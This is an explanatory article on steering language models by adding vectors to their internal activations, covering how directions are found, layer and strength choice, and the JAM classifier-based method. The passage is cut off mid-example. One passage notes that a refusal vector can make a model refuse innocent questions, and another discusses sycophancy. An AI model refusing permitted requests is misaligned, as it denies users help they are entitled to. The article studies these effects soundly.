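# Steering Language Models Through Their Internal Activations, and How It Compares With Fine-Tuning

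## What does it mean to steer a language model through its activations?

A language model writes text one word at a time, using the words so far to compute how likely each possible next word is and then picking one. Steering changes the intermediate numbers in this computation, called activations, so that the model writes different text. It leaves the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, unchanged. Most developers who want different behaviour either train the model further (fine-tuning) or word the request differently (prompting). Steering grew out of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where researchers first edited activations to find out what they did. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering now belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model, though they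 based this on their reading of earlier results and ran no new benchmark.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a transformer computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then chooses one: greedy decoding takes the likeliest, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, accordingly write the probability of a whole continuation as a product of single steps:

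P(w₁ … wₙ | W₀) = product over t of P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, W₀)

Here W₀ is the prompt and wₜ is the token at step t. Small changes can compound. If something makes a cheerful word slightly more likely early on, and the model writes that word, it becomes part of the input to every later step.

Inside the network each token is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector they started from, so that, writing hₗ for the vector as it enters layer l,

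hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (what layer l computes)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually credit this description to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

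An activation is the vector for one token at one layer; many papers call it a "hidden state". The model's weights are also numbers, but they stay the same for every user and question, while the model computes new activations for each input.

### The steering formula

Since every layer works by adding to the residual stream, an outsider can add something too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. That is all that steering does in its basic form. At a chosen layer, the activation h becomes

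h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations, and α is the strength, which sets how far to move along it. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Whoever does the steering must also decide which layer to edit and whether to edit every token or only some. The strength has no natural unit. Transformer layers rescale the stream before they process it, so what counts is the size of αv relative to h, and a large enough αv drowns out whatever the stream was carrying.

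Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give a now fairly standard example in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love" and used the difference as v, which is one of several ways to compute it. They then had the model continue the words "I hate you because". It wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with the vector added. The prompt and the weights were identical in both runs.

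### Four ways to change what a model does

Prompting changes only the input. A developer puts instructions or worked examples before the user's question, which changes the activations through the model's ordinary computation. Deleting the added text undoes the change. Ostermann and colleagues stress that prompting is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of the examples, so two prompts with the same meaning can produce different behaviour.

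Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples, using an optimisation procedure that can change all the model's weights to make the desired text more probable. The examples can be model answers for the network to imitate, or human judgements about which of two answers is better, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the old weights plus a change containing as many numbers as the model itself. Ostermann and colleagues class fine-tuning as hard to reverse. Anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can go back to them, but they can't be recovered from the new weights alone, and there is no setting for keeping only half of the change.

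Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than the model contains. Hu and colleagues proposed it on the hypothesis that the change needed to adapt a model is far simpler than the model itself. They freeze each original weight matrix W and train a correction to it, so that W becomes W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, a 12,288 by 12,288 attention matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 when r = 4. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. After training, an engineer can add BA to W so that the model runs at its original speed, or subtract BA to recover the original weights.

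Steering changes the activations and leaves the input and weights unchanged. Setting α to zero undoes it immediately, and an operator can also adjust α between requests or between tokens. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping the landscape the computation travels through, prompting to moving its starting point, and steering to deflecting its path. This comparison is useful but separates the methods too sharply. Turner and colleagues liken their vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that many layers already add as part of their weights, so some steering amounts to a small weight change.

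Developers can also change the decoding rule, for instance by lowering the probability of certain tokens before one is sampled. This acts on the model's final scores, after the layers have run.

### Reading a property and changing it

Much of the argument over steering depends on the difference between finding that an activation correlates with some property of the text and showing that the activation helps to produce that property. An experiment that predates transformers shows the difference clearly. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design that carries a single internal state forward as it processes text, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

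The researchers found that one of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, close to the 92.88% achieved by a classifier using all 4,096 units. This shows that the unit contains information about sentiment, but not whether the network uses that information when generating text.

So the researchers fixed the unit at +1 or −1 for every step and let the network write. At +1 it wrote reviews from contented customers, and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. The evidence is a set of printed samples with no success rate. The control was also imperfect, since one review from the negative run opens with "Great little item" before complaining. Still, the researchers changed only the unit, so the difference between the two sets of reviews must come from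 it.

In a causal intervention, researchers set an internal quantity to a chosen value and observe what happens to the output. The observational counterpart is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that the literature often fails to distinguish the two. It proposes separate definitions, under which a model can form a linear representation without using it. A model has *formed* a linear representation of a property at some layer if there is a matrix W and a constant b such that Wh + b, where h is the activation at that layer, predicts the property across a stated set of inputs with an average error below a stated tolerance. It *uses* the representation if replacing h with an edited version changes the output as a change in the property should.

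Steering intervenes on a model's activations, so it can provide causal evidence that a probe cannot. However, while a vector that reliably makes text more cheerful is a cause of cheerful text, the model may ordinarily produce such text in some other way. For similar reasons, Ostermann and colleagues warn that successful steering can give researchers a misleading sense that they understand the model.

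### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding an arbitrary vector to an activation, as the formula h + αv allows, could produce gibberish. The usual reason for expecting better is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has no agreed wording. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah concedes that an influential earlier statement by the same team confused the idea that each concept has a single direction with the idea that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the mathematical property more fundamental. That property consists of two claims that experiments can test.

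- **Composition as addition.** When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their separate representations. If d₁ and d₂ are the directions for two concepts and x₁ and x₂ their intensities, the activation contains x₁d₁ + x₂d₂. Adding a vector for French and a vector for politeness should therefore yield polite French.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. Doubling α on a politeness vector should make the text more polite without making it about something else.

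The scaling claim is empirical, and it may be false for some quantities. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions that encode a value, such as a coordinate or a cosine. Along these directions, a longer vector represents a different value, not a stronger version of the same one.

If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a little algebra shows what steering does to it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that, on the linear view, the strength of a concept shows up as the projection of the activation onto the concept's direction. Take v to have length 1. The projection of h is then the dot product h·v, and after steering it is

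(h + αv)·v = h·v + α

so the concept rises by exactly α. For some other concept with direction u, the projection changes by α(v·u). That is zero when the two directions stand at right angles. When they do not, steering towards one concept drags the other along, and here the geometry already predicts side effects, meaning any changes in behaviour other than the intended one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that right angles are rarely perfect in practice, that directions can drift from layer to layer, and that partial agreement with the hypothesis is often enough for steering anyway.

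Steering needs only the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent some concepts as directions, and needs it only for the concept being steered. The strong form holds that models represent all concepts this way, but researchers have found exceptions, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test was never among the "some". They want every claim to name its model, layer, concept and test data, and one of their examples shows why. Researchers trained a small transformer on move records from the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes. The probes scored 62–75% at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% at telling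 whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's. Anyone who had tested only for black and white could have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. By the survey's count, the number of new papers using the hypothesis's name rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025, and much of that work relies on the hypothesis to justify its methods without testing it.

### From image generators to activation addition

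This arithmetic is older than today's language models. By 2013 researchers working on word vectors had found that taking the vector for "King", subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "Queen". *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) applied the same arithmetic to a network that generates pictures of faces. Using single examples gave unstable results, but averaging three examples of each kind gave consistent ones, and a "turn" vector made from faces looking left and right could rotate new faces. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) made unsmiling faces smile by computing z + αz_smiling, where z is the network's internal code for an image. This is the steering formula in different notation. Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit brought the idea to generated text in 2017. Subramani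 and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a frozen language model in 2022, but needed a separate optimisation for each one. In 2023 Turner and colleagues removed the optimisation with activation addition, which needs only a pair of contrasting prompts and a subtraction. At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

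### Helpful, honest and harmless

Steering a model to talk about weddings demonstrates the method well but has little practical use. Most of the goals that matter to developers come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that calls an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, works efficiently, and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, is truthful about its own abilities, and is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and declines to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues first pursued these goals by prompting alone, using 14 invented conversations that totalled about 4,600 words. *Training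 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept the definition and turned to fine-tuning, but acknowledged that such training might align a model only on the surface.

That concession applies at least as much to steering, especially when the aim is honesty. Askell and colleagues insist that an assistant must do more than imitate what a humble, honest expert would be expected to say. A vector that makes a model write "I am not certain" more often has changed its tone, but researchers have to compare the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy to know whether it is better calibrated.

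Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria also conflict. For example, no answer to a harmful request can be both fully helpful and fully harmless. A steering vector for refusal can therefore score well on tests of harmlessness but badly on tests of helpfulness if it makes the model refuse innocent questions too.

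## How is a steering direction found?

Any vector v with the same dimension as h fits the formula h + αv, so the problem is to find one that changes the intended property and little else. Researchers usually run the model on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then compute v from the activations. They can also choose v from a dictionary of directions learned by a separate network, or copy it from the model's weights. Some of these methods involve training a probe or a dictionary, but none trains the intervention itself, unlike methods that learn v by gradient descent.

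### One pair of prompts

Activation addition needs two short prompts, p₊ with the property and p₋ without it. In Turner and colleagues' procedure, the program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations entering layer l. It then subtracts:

v = h₊ − h₋

This gives one difference vector for each token position. The program runs the model on the user's prompt up to layer l, adds αv at the chosen token positions, and then runs the remaining layers.

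The subtraction is necessary because h₊ encodes far more than the property, including that the text is in English and has only just begun. Subtracting removes whatever the two prompts share but leaves every difference between them in v. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the words that tend to follow them, and we can't separate these differences using a single pair.

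Turner and colleagues ran about 500,000 tokens of web text through GPT-2-XL with and without a wedding vector to check what one pair of prompts had captured. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. The largest decreases were smaller and had no obvious theme. They also built vectors from single words on other topics. At a strength of 2, these vectors made continuations 5–20% more relevant to the topic, as scored by GPT-3.5, for every topic except art.

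### Averaging over many pairs

The obvious remedy for accidental differences is to use more examples. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced, averages over a whole dataset. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which tests the method on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, defines its steering vector as the mean difference between activations with and without the desired behaviour. This is the difference in means:

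v = (average positive activation) − (average negative activation)

Suppose that activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two polite texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two rude ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The polite average is (4, 1) and the rude average is (1, 2), so v = (3, −1). Now take a new activation, (2, 2), and steer it at two strengths:

α = 1: (2, 2) + (3, −1) = (5, 1)

α = 3: (2, 2) + (9, −3) = (11, −1)

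The first result is identical to one of the polite examples. The second is far from all four examples, none of which has a first number above 5 or a negative second number. The later layers still have to process it, and we can't predict from the four examples what they will do with it.

The pairs are often made from multiple-choice questions, each shown once with the answer that displays the behaviour and once with the other answer. Since the question is the same both times, its subject cancels out. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses such pairs for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

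Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not those that recur in every pair. If all the polite texts are also longer, v will contain length as well as politeness. The choice of examples therefore matters, and the most realistic examples aren't always the best. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set out to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to get stuck in loops. Astra wrote short artificial texts with and without repetition and used them to compute a direction for looping. This direction worked substantially better than one computed from the small model's real answers. One plausible reason is that real looping answers differ from real successful ones in many other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem.

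### Principal components and probes

Principal component analysis can also get a direction from the same activations, by finding the line along which they vary most. For the four activations above, the first principal component lies along (3, −1), which is exactly the difference in means. In this example, the gap between the polite and rude averages accounts for most of the variation, 10 of the 14 units of squared distance from the overall average.

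The two methods can easily disagree when the texts also vary in topic. For example, we could add a third number to each activation for its topic, 10 for cooking and −10 for sport, with one text on each topic in each group. The polite texts then have activations (3, 1, 10) and (5, 1, −10), and the rude ones have (1, 1, 10) and (1, 3, −10). The difference in means is (3, −1, 0), which correctly leaves topic out. But the first principal component points almost entirely along the third number because topic varies more than politeness does, so steering with it would mainly move the text between cooking and sport.

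Researchers can avoid this by subtracting within pairs first. Pairing the texts by topic gives the differences (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0), whose main direction is roughly (1, −0.4, 0). However, standard software subtracts the average of the differences before it looks for the principal component, and that average is the direction the researcher wants. This leaves (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which describe only how the two pairs differ from each other. Reversing the sign of one difference beforehand solves the problem and gives (3, −1, 0). A principal component also has no built-in sign, so someone has to check which end is the polite one.

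A linear probe supplies a direction too. The usual kind computes the probability that an activation h has the property as

p = s(w·h + b)

where s is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probability rises fastest along w, so w can serve as the steering vector. (A classifier can also supply the smallest edit that carries a given activation across its boundary, which is a method of its own.)

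With the original four activations, a probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the groups has w along (1, 0). The first number alone separates polite from rude texts, so the probe gives the second no weight, even though the second is lower on average in polite texts. The probe still classifies the texts correctly, but steering along (1, 0) leaves the second number unchanged, so it reproduces only part of the difference between the groups. A probe can also do the opposite and give weight to a number that is unrelated to the property, because it cancels noise in another number.

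Probes can also help choose where to steer. Inference-time intervention, a method by Li and colleagues, uses probes to find the attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) whose activations differ between true and false statements, then adds vectors only at those heads. It needs dozens of examples, whereas Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, needs two.

Results have been hard to compare because researchers find steering directions in different ways. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) argued that the field lacked a consistent evaluation. They proposed a common framework and tested it on multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing.

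### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need examples of a property that someone has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its directions without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard formulas. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

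z = f(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

In the SAEs they use, f sets to zero every entry that falls below a learned threshold. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

so the network must reconstruct h accurately while using as few entries as it can. The constant λ sets the balance between these goals. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec, written here as d_f for feature f, is that feature's direction.

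Steering takes four steps. The program encodes h to get z. It computes the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. It replaces the value z_f of one feature with a chosen value α, an operation known as clamping, and leaves the other entries alone. Then it decodes the edited list z′ and adds the error back:

h′ = z′W_dec + b_dec + e

Without the last term the model would continue from an imperfect copy of its own activation, and its behaviour could change even if nobody had clamped anything. With that term, almost everything cancels, and

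h′ = h + (α − z_f)d_f

Clamping therefore adds a vector whose strength depends on how active the feature already is. If α is 100 and the feature is inactive, the program adds 100 times d_f. If the feature is already at 60, it adds only 40 times d_f. Setting α to 0 removes the feature. Anthropic used clamping in May 2024 for Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

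Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's. The encoder detects features, and a direction that detects a feature well may include more than the feature itself. Probe weights are doubtful as steering directions for much the same reason.

The features come without names, so developers have to label them at the end, whereas other methods begin with labelling. Developers often ask a language model to describe the texts on which a feature is most active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had already tagged by subject. For each post they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold, and scored how well the predictions matched the real tags. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that scored poorly on a separate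 test of influence over the model's output.

Researchers need to test a feature's influence because a sensible label doesn't guarantee that the feature will have a steering effect. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes 10 groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, for example, three candidates all looked related to blue. The researchers assembled the groups to have this structure, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

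### Directions already in the weights

A trained model contains a large supply of ready-made vectors. Inside each feed-forward step there are thousands of neurons, units that each compute a single number, and the output of the step is a weighted sum:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i on the current token, and wᵢ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, as a steering vector does, but at a strength that depends on the context. To steer with neuron i, a researcher adds wᵢ directly, whatever the context.

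Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this idea on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each task using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words that their output vectors promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they changed behaviour about as well as trained methods. These vectors need no labelled examples, although the search for them depends on descriptions written by other models.

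Researchers had mostly given up on single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), argues that they should have looked at what a neuron adds when it is active, rather than at what activates it. Steering depends on what the neuron adds. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

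Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise defend neurons as predictable units that short descriptions can capture. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer they studied raised one model's prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models. For the same rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. These counts describe a model's ordinary computation, so they don't contradict the steering result. They suggest that one neuron at its usual activity makes little difference, and that steering with a single neuron means pushing it much harder than the model normally does.

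The website *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the model Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It answered that it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. Most neurons are evidently poor vectors for changing a model's identity, so the selection step matters a great deal. The evidence is limited to one prompt, and a language model assigned all the labels.

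Even a single number in an activation can be a useful target for steering. When a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix, each number xᵢ sets how much of column i is added to the result. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, steered individual numbers in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and tested the model on yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering all 128 numbers in the head's output raised this to 73.70% with the better of two existing methods, while steering only number 84 gave 74.53%. They sampled one number in four, and the best of 32 candidates will score well partly by luck. But steering some other numbers in the same head lowered accuracy, which supports their view that steering the whole vector mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

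Feng and colleagues choose the numbers by scoring how consistently each one differs in the same direction between positive and negative examples. A number's score is the share of pairs in which it is higher in the positive example or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger. In the politeness example, the pair differences were (2, 0) and (4, −2). The first number is higher in both pairs, so it scores 1. The second is lower in one pair and equal in the other, so it scores 0.5. The size of the differences doesn't affect the score, so a few extreme examples cannot dominate it.

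Researchers can also calculate which direction promotes a given word. The Jacobian of a computation is a table of derivatives showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this table over many prompts and token positions. Combining the average with the model's stored token vectors gives, for each token, the direction in which a small step raises that token's score fastest. Shone and Dunlap used the same lens to identify what the neurons they studied promote.

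*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests these directions on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters by adding a word's vector about halfway through the layers. In 18 of the models, this made the word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the 300 words tried. This is a strong result for a calculation that uses no contrasting examples, but it covers only single words. Adding the J-lens vector for "honest" can make a model more likely to say that word without making the model honest.

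### Choosing the layer and the tokens

None of the methods specifies which layer to steer, so researchers mostly try several. Early layers have done little processing, so their activations still mostly reflect the individual word. An edit in the last layers has little remaining computation to influence and tends to promote particular words. Consistent with this, Turner and colleagues report that the middle layers work best, but their wedding vector already worked at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48. The best layer also depends on the model. The exception among the 19 models was Qwen3-8B, where J-lens vectors succeeded for only 52% of words at a layer 53% of the way through the network, but for 98.7% of words at a layer 73% of the way through.

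Researchers normally add a steering vector at the same layer where they computed it. Neurons may be less tied to a particular layer, since Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

The choice of tokens matters because attention can carry the effects of an edit from one token to all later ones. Steering every token exposes each one to its own edit and the effects of earlier edits, and the total effect grows as the text gets longer. Activation addition edits only some of the prompt's tokens. Inference-time intervention edits every token, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, who include even the start-of-text marker. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares steering throughout with steering only while the model writes its answer, and chooses the second. One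 practical advantage is that steering then doesn't affect how the model processes the user's question.

### Choosing the strength

When α is too small, the later layers absorb the change and the text stays the same. When it is too large, the text becomes repetitive or meaningless. Feng and colleagues scaled single numbers by factors of up to 100,000. As the factor grew, the model's next-token probabilities converged on a fixed set that depended on which number they had scaled and no longer on the prompt.

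The useful range lies in between, and because activations tend to get larger with depth, the same α is a weaker push in a later layer. Many researchers therefore measure strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream at the layer in question. The makers of *Neuron Persona Library* set

c = ±α × r / ‖w‖

where c is the multiple of the neuron's vector w that they add, and r is the median length of the stream over the prompt's tokens. With α = 1 the push is as long as a typical activation. They began at 1.25 and retried at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 whenever the reply was incoherent, and the whole exercise needed more than a million retries. So a strength that suits one vector can easily be too much for another, even after adjusting for length.

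To set α systematically, researchers need a score that penalises both kinds of failure. Jørgensen and Hansen use the score from the benchmark AxBench. An LLM judge, a language model that grades text, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the target concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. An unsteered answer with grades of 2, 2 and 0 and a clumsy steered one with 1, 1 and 2 have the same ordinary average, 1.33. Their harmonic means are 0 and 1.2, which keeps the search for α from settling on no steering. AxBench uses one strength for all features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values, from 100 to 575, for each feature separately.

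Strength can also vary with the input, as it does when a feature is clamped. Feng and colleagues multiply each chosen number by a factor instead of adding a constant, so a number that is near zero for an input stays near zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compares a fixed strength with one scaled to the size of the residual stream. Scaling gave the best average score from an LLM judge, but a fixed strength often produced more samples with a large change. The study used a fixed strength of 5 for its main results.

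All of this assumes that increasing α strengthens the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a counterexample, a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a direction with this property, so the experiment shows that such directions exist, but not that averaged vectors usually behave this way. Hewitt rejects the idea that averaged vectors are more natural, calling averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces odd objects too. A researcher who has tested a vector at one strength should test it again before using it at another.

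### Rotating the activation

Some methods turn the activation towards v without changing its length. Each layer rescales the residual stream before processing it, so the layer mainly receives the activation's direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes a push as tilting "the direction that later blocks read".

The politeness example shows how steering strength affects an activation's direction and length. The activation (2, 2) has a length of 2.8. Steering with v = (3, −1) at α = 1 gives (5, 1), which has turned by 34 degrees and has a length of 5.1. Steering at α = 3 gives (11, −1), which has turned by 50 degrees and has a length of 11. Tripling the strength therefore adds only 16 degrees of turn but more than doubles the length. However large α is, the activation can't turn by more than 63 degrees, the angle between it and v.

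The added length weakens the effect of whatever later layers contribute, including the network's response to the user's question. Each later layer adds its own result to the stream, and because the layer worked from a rescaled activation, that result is no larger than usual. Suppose the next layer adds (0, 1). This turns the steered activation (5, 1) by about 10 degrees. If (5, 1) had first been shortened to its original length, giving (2.77, 0.55), the same addition would turn it by 18 degrees.

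Rotation avoids this by setting the angle directly. Write ĥ for h scaled to length 1, and u for the direction at right angles to h that remains after removing from v whatever part lies along h, also scaled to length 1. Rotating by an angle θ gives

h′ = ‖h‖ (ĥ cos θ + u sin θ)

The vector's length stays at ‖h‖ for every θ, and equal increases in θ rotate it by equal amounts. Rotation can still go too far, since at 90 degrees the vector has no component along its original direction.

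Another argument for curved paths is that some concepts do not lie along a straight line. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, and found that its activations for the seven days form a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where there are no days, while a path around the edge passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Rotating the whole activation doesn't necessarily follow the edge, because the circle may not be centred on zero, so a researcher has to find the circle first.

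## How does one complete method work, from classifier to controlled text?

A linear probe gives both a steering direction and a boundary between activations that have a property and activations that lack it. We can therefore calculate how far an activation must move to cross that boundary. *JAM* ("Just A Move"; Huang, Chen and Umrawal, 2025) builds a complete method on this calculation and uses the same procedure for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and toxicity. The model writes a draft answer, and a classifier checks the draft's activations. If they fall on the wrong side of the boundary, a program moves them just far enough to cross it, and the model writes the answer again.

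### Data, labels and two tokens

JAM needs a separate classifier for each attribute, trained on answers that have the attribute (label 1) and answers that lack it (label 0). For helpfulness and harmlessness, Huang and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. For honesty, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer with common misconceptions. They report using more than 1,000 examples per attribute in one place and 500 in another, with a fifth of the data set aside for testing.

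Preference data are not well suited to labeling individual answers. The people who rated answers for HH-RLHF compared two at a time and picked the better one, so they could reject a harmless answer because the other was even safer, or pick a harmful one because the other was worse. The classifier has to classify each answer on its own, using a fixed boundary. Even a classifier that could detect harmlessness perfectly from the activations would therefore fail to match some of these labels.

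An answer consists of many tokens, each with its own activation at every layer, and JAM uses only two of them. If the prompt has K tokens and the model generates M more, the program takes the activation of token K, the last one in the prompt, and of token K + M, the last one in the answer. It joins them end to end:

h = [h_K, h_K+M]

In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so h has 8,192. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so only the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole prompt, and only the last token of the answer can reflect the whole exchange.

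Both activations come from layer 20 of the model's 32. Huang and colleagues chose this layer after a small preliminary experiment in which Llama-3-8B wrote 30 tokens in reply to each of 10 prompts. The activations for different prompts grew further apart as the answers got longer, and this pattern was more stable beyond about layer 15. That is weak support for choosing layer 20. Answers to different questions contain different words, so their activations ought to differ, and the experiment didn't measure whether any of the differences had to do with harmlessness or honesty.

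The accuracy of the classifiers is better evidence. They are support vector machines, the widest-gap kind of probe from the politeness example, but they allow some errors where the groups overlap. On the held-out examples they performed as follows:

| Attribute | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Harmlessness | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. Huang and colleagues conclude that a linear boundary captures the attributes effectively. That conclusion is fair for honesty, but the harmlessness classifier is wrong about three times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing on evenly split data. With about 200 test examples, sampling error alone is around six points either way.

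These figures matter because JAM uses the classifier to choose which answers to change and in which direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across model families, steering with a difference in means works better when the positive and negative activations are more clearly separated. If the same is true of JAM, harmlessness should be the hardest of the three to steer.

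### The smallest move

Like other linear probes, the classifier computes w·h + b. It assigns label 1 if the result is positive and label 0 if it is negative, so the boundary consists of all the activations for which the result is exactly zero. Suppose h has label 0. We want the shortest vector δ that brings it to the boundary:

w·(h + δ) + b = 0

We can split any δ into a part that lies along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles has a dot product of zero with w, so it makes δ longer without bringing h any closer to the boundary. The shortest δ therefore has no such part and must be a multiple of w. Writing δ = tw and substituting gives

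w·h + t‖w‖² + b = 0

t = −(w·h + b) / ‖w‖²

and the length of the move is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖.

Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (1, −2). Then

w·h = 3 − 8 = −5

‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25

t = 5/25 = 0.2

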